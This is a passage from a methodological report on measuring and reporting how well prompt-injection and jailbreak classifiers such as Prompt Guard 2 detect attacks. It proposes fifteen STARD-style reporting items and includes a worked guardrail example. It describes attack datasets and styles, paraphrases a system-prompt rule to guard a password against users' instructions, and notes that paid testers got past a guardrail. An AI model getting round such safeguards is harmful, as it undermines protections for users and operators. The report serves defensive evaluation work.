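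**Attack mix.** About a third of Fomin's jailbreaks come from a multilingual collection, while Meta's 97.5% is for English. Language can't explain the whole gap, because even if the model missed every prompt in that collection, it would have caught only about 74% of the rest.

The average for planted injections covers two very different sources. About 14,300 come from BIPIA's emails, tables and code, and 10,000 from the LLMail email challenge. A rate of 37.3% could mean catching 91% of the LLMail attacks and none of BIPIA's, or 63% of BIPIA's and none of LLMail's. Fomin gives separate results by dataset only for the probe, so the developer of an email agent can't tell which is closer to the truth.

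**Contamination.** Meta trained on public attack collections, which may include some that Fomin used. Any overlap would tend to raise Fomin's detection rates, so it can't explain why they are lower than Meta's. If there is overlap, the model could do even worse on new attacks. Overlap between Meta's own training and test data would raise the 97.5% figure, and nobody outside Meta can check for it.

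### A perfect score that may come from the system prompt

The 100% on password extraction, apparently the model's best result, may have little to do with the attacks. Every input in this set begins with the same system prompt, which includes an instruction to guard a secret password regardless of "what instructions they provide". Fomin joined all the messages in a conversation into one text before running Prompt Guard 2. If the system prompt alone triggered a flag, the model would have flagged all 10,114 inputs, whatever the user wrote.

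ProtectAI's and Deepset's detectors also scored 100.0% on this group, and Fomin gave them whole conversations too. Three perfect scores on 10,114 varied attempts would be surprising if the detectors were responding to the attempts themselves. A simple control would be to put harmless questions after the same system prompt and count the flags. The extraction data contain no harmless inputs, so the published result can't show whether the detectors flagged the attempts or the system prompt.

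### The same questions about the independent test

Fomin's evaluation is also multi-gate, and it takes its labels from the source datasets. The participants domain therefore has a high risk of bias here too. Fomin doesn't state the threshold for Prompt Guard 2, but does give the model's size, the method for dividing long inputs and the false positive rate.

Joining whole conversations also departs from the use Meta describes, which is scanning user prompts and untrusted data. An email agent, for example, would normally pass the detector only the email. The extra text could raise or lower the detection rate, and the extraction result suggests the effect may be large.

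Fomin left out InjecAgent, which plants attacks in tool responses, because Prompt Guard 2 can't read the formal descriptions of tools in those inputs. A developer could still have given the model the text of each tool response. The exclusion makes little difference to the overall rate, since catching all 1,054 InjecAgent attacks would have raised the model's detection rate for planted injections from 37.3% to about 40%.

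The 0.4% false positive rate deserves as much suspicion as the detection rates. It comes only from datasets that contain no attacks, mostly ordinary instructions and office emails. It leaves out the benign emails in BIPIA, which were much harder for one of Fomin's LLM judges to classify. On the long documents in LongPIBench, Prompt Guard 2 flagged up to 95% of benign inputs. Length alone is unlikely to explain that. If each segment had an independent 0.4% chance of being flagged, a document would need about 750 segments to have a 95% chance of at least one flag.

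Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and the paper proposes a rival kind of classifier, so Fomin has an interest in finding weaknesses in existing products. But the results don't simply favor Fomin's classifier. At matched false positive rates, Fomin's probe beat Prompt Guard 2 only on plain harmful requests (45.8% against 36.7%), which Prompt Guard 2 isn't meant to detect.

Fomin's figure for planted injections is more applicable to the email agent than Meta's headline figure, because many of those attacks arrive in emails, but it is still too uncertain to use as a forecast. Meta has published Prompt Guard 2's weights, so the developer can test it on a few hundred of the agent's own emails, with and without planted instructions, at the threshold the agent will use. This would be a small multi-gate study with its own flaws, but it would measure the classifier's performance in its intended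 use.

As of August 2026, Meta still recommended Prompt Guard 2 to developers and listed no successor. Meta could make the published evaluation much easier to judge by reporting the threshold, the numbers of attacks and benign inputs, and the names of the training datasets. It could also publish a flag rate from its own production traffic, as Anthropic did for Constitutional Classifiers++.

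## Proposed reporting norms for detection rates

The details missing from Meta's model card for Prompt Guard 2 would have fitted in a few lines, and the model's developers must have known them all. Much of what readers need to judge a detection rate is similarly easy to report.

### Fifteen items

The norms below follow the order in which an evaluation is carried out. STARD item numbers refer to the 2015 list. STARD-AI keeps those items but renumbers most of them, so the table cites STARD-AI only for what it adds or changes. For example, the two-by-two table of results is item 23 in STARD 2015 and item 30 in STARD-AI.

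| | What to report | Clinical source | Minimum acceptable statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended use | STARD 3; STARD-AI 15d | What the classifier screens, where it sits in the system, and what happens to a flagged input |
| 2 | Target condition | STARD 12b; QUADAS-3 target condition domain | A one-sentence definition of an attack, with an example; whether the attack has to succeed; the unit counted (message, session or attacker) |
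| 3 | Source and selection of attacks and benign inputs | STARD 6 to 9; STARD-AI 11 and 28; QUADAS-3 participants domain | Each source by name, the number of inputs from it, and whether they form a random, consecutive or convenience sample |
| 4 | Overlap audit (partly new) | STARD-AI 15b, 25 and 29 | What the evaluator searched, how, and how many copies turned up; otherwise "overlap unknown" |
| 5 | Version and threshold | STARD 10a and 12a; STARD-AI 13; QUADAS-3 index test domain | The exact version, the threshold, and the data used to choose it |
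| 6 | Reference standard and blinding | STARD 10b and 13b; STARD-AI 12 | Who or what labelled the inputs, and whether they could see the classifier's verdicts; for a judge model, its version, prompt and error rates against human labels |
| 7 | Verification of unflagged inputs | STARD 16; QUADAS-3 target condition domain | How many flagged and how many unflagged inputs reviewers checked, and how they chose them |
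| 8 | Sample sizes | STARD 18 | The numbers of attacks and benign inputs, the number of separate templates or authors behind them, and the reason for these numbers |
| 9 | Attacker conditions (new) | None | What attackers knew, what they could see, their time and pay, and when they stopped; otherwise "fixed prompts only" |
| 10 | Two-by-two table | STARD 19 and 23; QUADAS-3 analysis domain | The four counts, and how many inputs the evaluator excluded and why |
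| 11 | Indeterminate outputs | STARD 15 | The number among attacks and among benign inputs, and whether the deployed system blocks or passes them |
| 12 | Error rates with intervals | STARD 24 | Detection rate and false positive rate at the same threshold, each with a 95% interval and the method behind it |
| 13 | Results by stratum | STARD 17, 21a and 21b | Both error rates for groups defined beforehand, including the worst |
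| 14 | Dates and retesting (partly new) | STARD 8 | When the attacks date from, when the test took place, and what would trigger another |
| 15 | Funding, conflicts and unreported tests | STARD 28 and 30; STARD-AI 39 | Who paid for the test, who ran it, what they sell, and whether they ran other tests that the report omits |

A report should answer every item, but "not done" and "unknown" are acceptable answers. A developer who never looked at unflagged traffic can comply with item 7 by saying so. The list therefore sets no minimum quality, but readers would know what was missing.

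Item 9 is the only one without a clinical source, because STARD assumes that nobody is trying to beat the test. Items 4 and 14 extend clinical items. STARD-AI has an item on how developers divided their data, but none on whether anyone searched the training data for copies of the test. STARD covers recruitment dates but not when a result goes out of date. For infectious diseases, the FDA handles that through its own rules.

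The last part of item 15, a statement that no other tests exist, is a substitute for registration. Bossuyt and colleagues added registration to STARD in 2015 partly to prevent selective reporting, since a published plan shows readers which results to expect. Classifier developers rarely have a registry to use, and a test on a public benchmark takes minutes, so a developer can easily run ten and publish the best three. The statement is weaker than registration, but a former employee or a leaked document could prove it false, which gives a company some reason to be careful.

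### A short version for model cards

Fifteen items are too many for a model card, let alone an abstract. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of checklists for medical AI, describes the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to using it.

Short summaries also tend to omit important figures. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* checked 51 abstracts against STARD for Abstracts. Only 8 gave an accuracy estimate with its statistical uncertainty, and 28 gave the numbers of participants with and without the condition.

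A model card or abstract should therefore contain at least these six items:

- the definition of an attack (item 2)
- the sources of the attacks and benign inputs (item 3)
- any known overlap with the training data (item 4)
- the version and threshold (item 5)
- the attacker conditions (item 9)
- the four counts (item 10)

The counts come before the error rates because readers can use them to calculate both rates and a rough interval for each, but can't recover the counts from "97.5% at 1% false positives" alone. Meta's card for Prompt Guard 2 fully meets one of the six norms, the definition of an attack.

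Omitting the reference standard (item 6) from the short version is harder to defend. A summary of a human-labelled test can probably leave it out, but a card whose labels came from a judge model should include it, because even a fairly good judge can make a detection rate of 90% look like 60%.

### Rewriting "detects 99% of jailbreaks"

Suppose a company advertises that the guardrail on its customer-service chatbot "detects 99% of jailbreaks". The figure comes from 500 public jailbreak prompts, of which the guardrail flagged 495. After some further testing, a compliant model card might contain this paragraph:

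> A jailbreak is any message written to get help that the chatbot's policy forbids, whether or not it works. One example is a role-play that ends by asking for another customer's address. In August 2026, version 2.3 of the classifier flagged 156 of 200 new jailbreaks (78%; 95% interval 68% to 88%) at a threshold of 0.80, chosen beforehand on other data. Ten paid testers wrote 20 jailbreaks each without seeing any verdicts. In a random sample of 10,000 customer messages from the same month, version 2.3 flagged 7 of 10 jailbreaks (70%; 35% to 93%) and 30 of 9,990 other messages (0.30%; 0.20% to 0.43%). Two reviewers labelled all 10,000 messages without seeing the verdicts. Of 500 public jailbreaks, 380 had copies in the training data. Version 2.3 flagged 115 of the remaining 120 (96%; 91% to 99%). When the ten testers could see whether each message got through, six obtained a forbidden answer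 within eight hours.

The old figure was calculated correctly, and the overlap audit alone would not have changed it much. The guardrail missed five public prompts, none of which had a copy in the training data, so excluding the test prompts that did have copies lowers the detection rate only from 99% to 96%. Most of the drop comes from the new attacks.

The interval for those attacks is adjusted because only ten people wrote them. With a correlation of 0.1 between results for prompts by the same author, the design effect is 2.9, so the 200 prompts provide about as much information as 69 independent ones. If all 200 were independent, the interval would run from 72% to 84%.

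The full report would add a table of counts:

| Inputs | Flagged | Passed | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New jailbreaks | 156 | 42 | 2 | 200 |
| Public jailbreaks, copies removed | 115 | 5 | 0 | 120 |
| Jailbreaks in customer traffic | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Other messages in customer traffic | 30 | 9,948 | 12 | 9,990 |
| Harmless messages that resemble jailbreaks | 24 | 176 | 0 | 200 |

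The guardrail gives no verdict on messages that are too long for it, but the chatbot answers them anyway, so they count as passes in both error rates. The last row gives a false positive rate of 12% (7.8% to 17.3%), which would matter to a customer whose users often ask about account security. In the two rows for customer traffic, 7 of the 37 flagged messages were real jailbreaks, or about one in five.

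The company could still put a one-line claim on its home page, such as "Flags 78% of new jailbreaks and 0.3% of ordinary messages." This is nearly as short as the original and gives a buyer both error rates.

### The cost of sampling real traffic

The random sample takes the most labor of any part of that evaluation. If each reviewer spends 20 seconds per message, two people who each label all 10,000 messages need about 110 hours in total, and in this example they find only ten jailbreaks. Even after that work, the interval for the detection rate in real traffic is wide, from 35% to 93%. If only one message in 10,000 were a jailbreak, they would need more than 11,000 hours to find 100.

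So it would be unreasonable to demand a single-gate study from every developer. Under item 3, evaluators would only need to report what kind of sample they used. But a developer can get half of the benefit of a single-gate study, the false positive rate, by labelling only the flagged messages. When attacks are rare, nearly all the traffic is benign, so the false positive rate is close to the number of false alarms divided by the number of messages. In the example, 30 of the 37 flagged messages are false alarms, and dividing 30 by 10,000 gives 0.30%, the same as from the full sample.

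If reviewers saw only flagged messages, they would know what the guardrail had decided. Mixing in 100 unflagged ones would help to hide that, and two people could label all 137 in about an hour and a half. The detection rate would then have to come from attacks collected elsewhere, with all the doubts about spectrum that this brings. (A hundred unflagged messages are far too few to estimate how many attacks got through.)

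Privacy is a more serious obstacle than cost, because customers may not expect a stranger to read what they typed into a chatbot. A report that uses real traffic should state who read the messages and what permission they had. This requirement would correspond to STARD-AI's item on ethics approval.

A company that sells a classifier but doesn't run the chatbot may have no traffic. Its customers do, and some might agree to run a script that returns only the flag rate, so nobody has to read any messages. A developer with neither traffic nor cooperative customers can report "no data from real use", so buyers would at least know to run their own test.

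### Details that could help attackers

Security teams will object that reporting some of these items helps attackers choose their methods. The objection has some merit for item 13. If a report states that a filter catches 95% of attacks written as stories but only 44% of those hidden in code, an attacker can choose to use code. Publishing examples of successful attacks is riskier still. Publishing the threshold probably helps attackers much less, because an attacker who sees only whether a message got through can't use the number directly.

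Most of the other items seem unlikely to help an attacker. An attacker could learn roughly how good the classifier is from the counts, intervals, dates, labelling method and source of funding, but not how to get past it.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that a developer leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that third party. For a classifier, the public report could give error rates for every stratum but identify the weakest only as "stratum F", with its description and examples in a confidential annex. The third party's statement should confirm that the annex exists, that its counts match the public ones, and that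 everything in it was withheld only because it is sensitive. Without that last check, a developer could withhold embarrassing results by labelling them sensitive.

Secrecy also protects some classifiers better than others. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 and test it for weak points as often as they like, so withholding its results by stratum would mostly keep buyers from seeing them. The case for withholding results is stronger for a hosted classifier that bans accounts after repeated flags, because attackers who probe it risk losing their accounts.

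Outside testing could reduce how much developers need to disclose. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, launched a programme that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process images and text. A similar service for safety classifiers would make overlap between test and training data less likely without requiring developers to publish their training sources, though some test attacks might still resemble public ones.

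### What existing AI guidance covers

STREAM is also the closest existing model for this list. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It covers reports of benchmark tests for chemical and biological capabilities and comes with a three-page template. Like STARD, it deals only with reporting.

Several of STREAM's items match the proposed ones. It asks developers to state the number of test items, the exact model version and a measure of uncertainty. If a model grades the answers, the report should describe the grader and say whether it was compared with human graders or other automated ones. STREAM also requires a description of how evaluators tried to draw out the model's best performance. This is similar to item 9, because the equivalent for a classifier is how hard the attackers tried.

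The example in item 2 also comes from STREAM, which calls for reports to include a sample test item and a response. Clinical standards have no equivalent, but one would be useful here. Readers could have seen from a single example why ProtectAI's injection detector fell to an F1 of 0.000, because the "attacks" were plain harmful requests rather than injections.

STREAM's summary checklist has no item for overlap with training data. This may matter less for STREAM's purpose, because a model that has memorised a weapons benchmark looks more dangerous than it is, which gives its developer a reason to find and report the overlap. The developer of a classifier benefits from not checking for overlap, since a memorised test makes the classifier look better than it is. The checklist also has no items on false positives or unflagged inputs, which wouldn't make sense for a test of what a model knows.

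*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. All three included some of the details STREAM recommends, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The comparison suggests that developers could improve a lot by adopting one another's better reporting practices. Because the reports predate STREAM, the comparison can't show whether STREAM improves reporting.

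Government guidance has concentrated on measuring what models can do. In its January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The July 2026 guide from NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, builds on that draft. It recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring, state what the definition leaves out, and record each change they make to a test while developing it. It also recommends that they check automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample and consider whether a model has already seen the test. These recommendations support items 2, 4 and 6, but the guide excludes both safeguard testing and the interpretation of results.

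As the NAAIMES guide points out, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires developers to show that their model evaluations have internal and external validity and that others could reproduce them. Internal and external validity roughly correspond to the two ratings in QUADAS-3, risk of bias and applicability. A developer who has to demonstrate both kinds of validity for a model could use much the same evidence for the classifier that guards it.

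The NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) goes further on statistics than items 8 and 12. It shows how to use statistical models to estimate how difficult each test item is and how much of the variation in scores comes from different sources. A developer with enough data could use such a model to tell whether a low detection rate reflects hard attacks or a weak classifier. Requiring one from every developer would be excessive when many reports still lack a simple uncertainty interval.

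### Whether checklists change anything

Medicine's experience with STARD only modestly supports the idea that a checklist improves reporting. Bossuyt and colleagues report an average gain of 1.4 items after the 2003 statement (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2).

Two later studies each compared reporting in one journal before and after a policy change. *Radiology* made reporting checklists mandatory in February 2016. In *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) scored 39 of the journal's studies from 2015 and 27 from 2019 on 29 of the 30 STARD items. The median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5. *European Radiology* began to encourage, but not require, the use of STARD in mid-2017. In *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022) found that that journal's mean score rose from 15.1 to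 16.3 over the same years.

The totals hide large differences between items:

| Share of studies reporting | *Radiology*, 2015 | *Radiology*, 2019 | *European Radiology*, 2015 | *European Radiology*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% | 21% | 50% |
| Consecutive, random or convenience series | 56% | 93% | 45% | 54% |
| Cut-off for the index test | 59% | 70% | 45% | 49% |
| Blinding of those applying the reference standard | 26% | 37% | 21% | 26% |
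| Two-by-two table | 5% | 11% | 10% | 19% |
| Sample size and the reason for it | 5% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Handling of indeterminate results | 28% | 22% | 17% | 6% |

Nearly every study in *Radiology* had a flow diagram after the change, but only three of 27 had a two-by-two table. This is discouraging for item 10, because the table is only four numbers the authors already have. A missing table is as easy to spot as a missing diagram, so the difference probably reflects what editors and reviewers insisted on. The low figure for sample size is easier to understand, since authors can't honestly add a sample-size calculation after the study ends. The apparent falls in the last row involve few studies and could be due to chance.

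These before-and-after comparisons can't show that the policy caused the improvement, because neither study followed a journal that kept its policy unchanged. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* found that after STARD appeared, adherence rose from 65.3% to 74.1% for MRI and from 61.6% to 79.0% for CT, but stayed at about 72% for SPECT, a type of nuclear scan. Better reporting was more closely associated with a journal's impact factor than with whether its instructions mentioned STARD.

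None of this settles whether checklists change how researchers run their studies. In both radiology papers, the reviewers scored only what authors reported, so a badly designed study could score well. Classifier developers may likewise learn to write "convenience sample" and go on using one. Even that would help a little, because readers would know to doubt the detection rate. Items 4, 6 and 7 might do more, because admissions such as "overlap unknown" or "nobody checked unflagged inputs" look bad in print, and a developer can remove them only by doing the missing work or lying.

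Enforcement is likely to be weaker than in medicine. *Radiology* could refuse a paper submitted without a checklist, but a company can publish a detection rate on its own website without approval. Voluntary adoption also puts the more careful company at a disadvantage, because a developer who reports 78% on new attacks may lose customers to a rival who still advertises 99% on old ones.

Buyers are in the best position to change this. They can ask every vendor for the same six core items and refuse to compare figures that come without counts. Checking the answers need not take long. Reviewers of *European Radiology* took a median of 19.5 minutes to score an article on 29 items. They agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.58), so two people should check any report that decides a large purchase. NIST (2026) has invited procurement specialists and other users of AI evaluation reports to comment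 on AI 200-2, a draft it published in August. Benchmark hosts could also leave a classifier off a leaderboard until its developer supplies the version, the threshold and the four counts.
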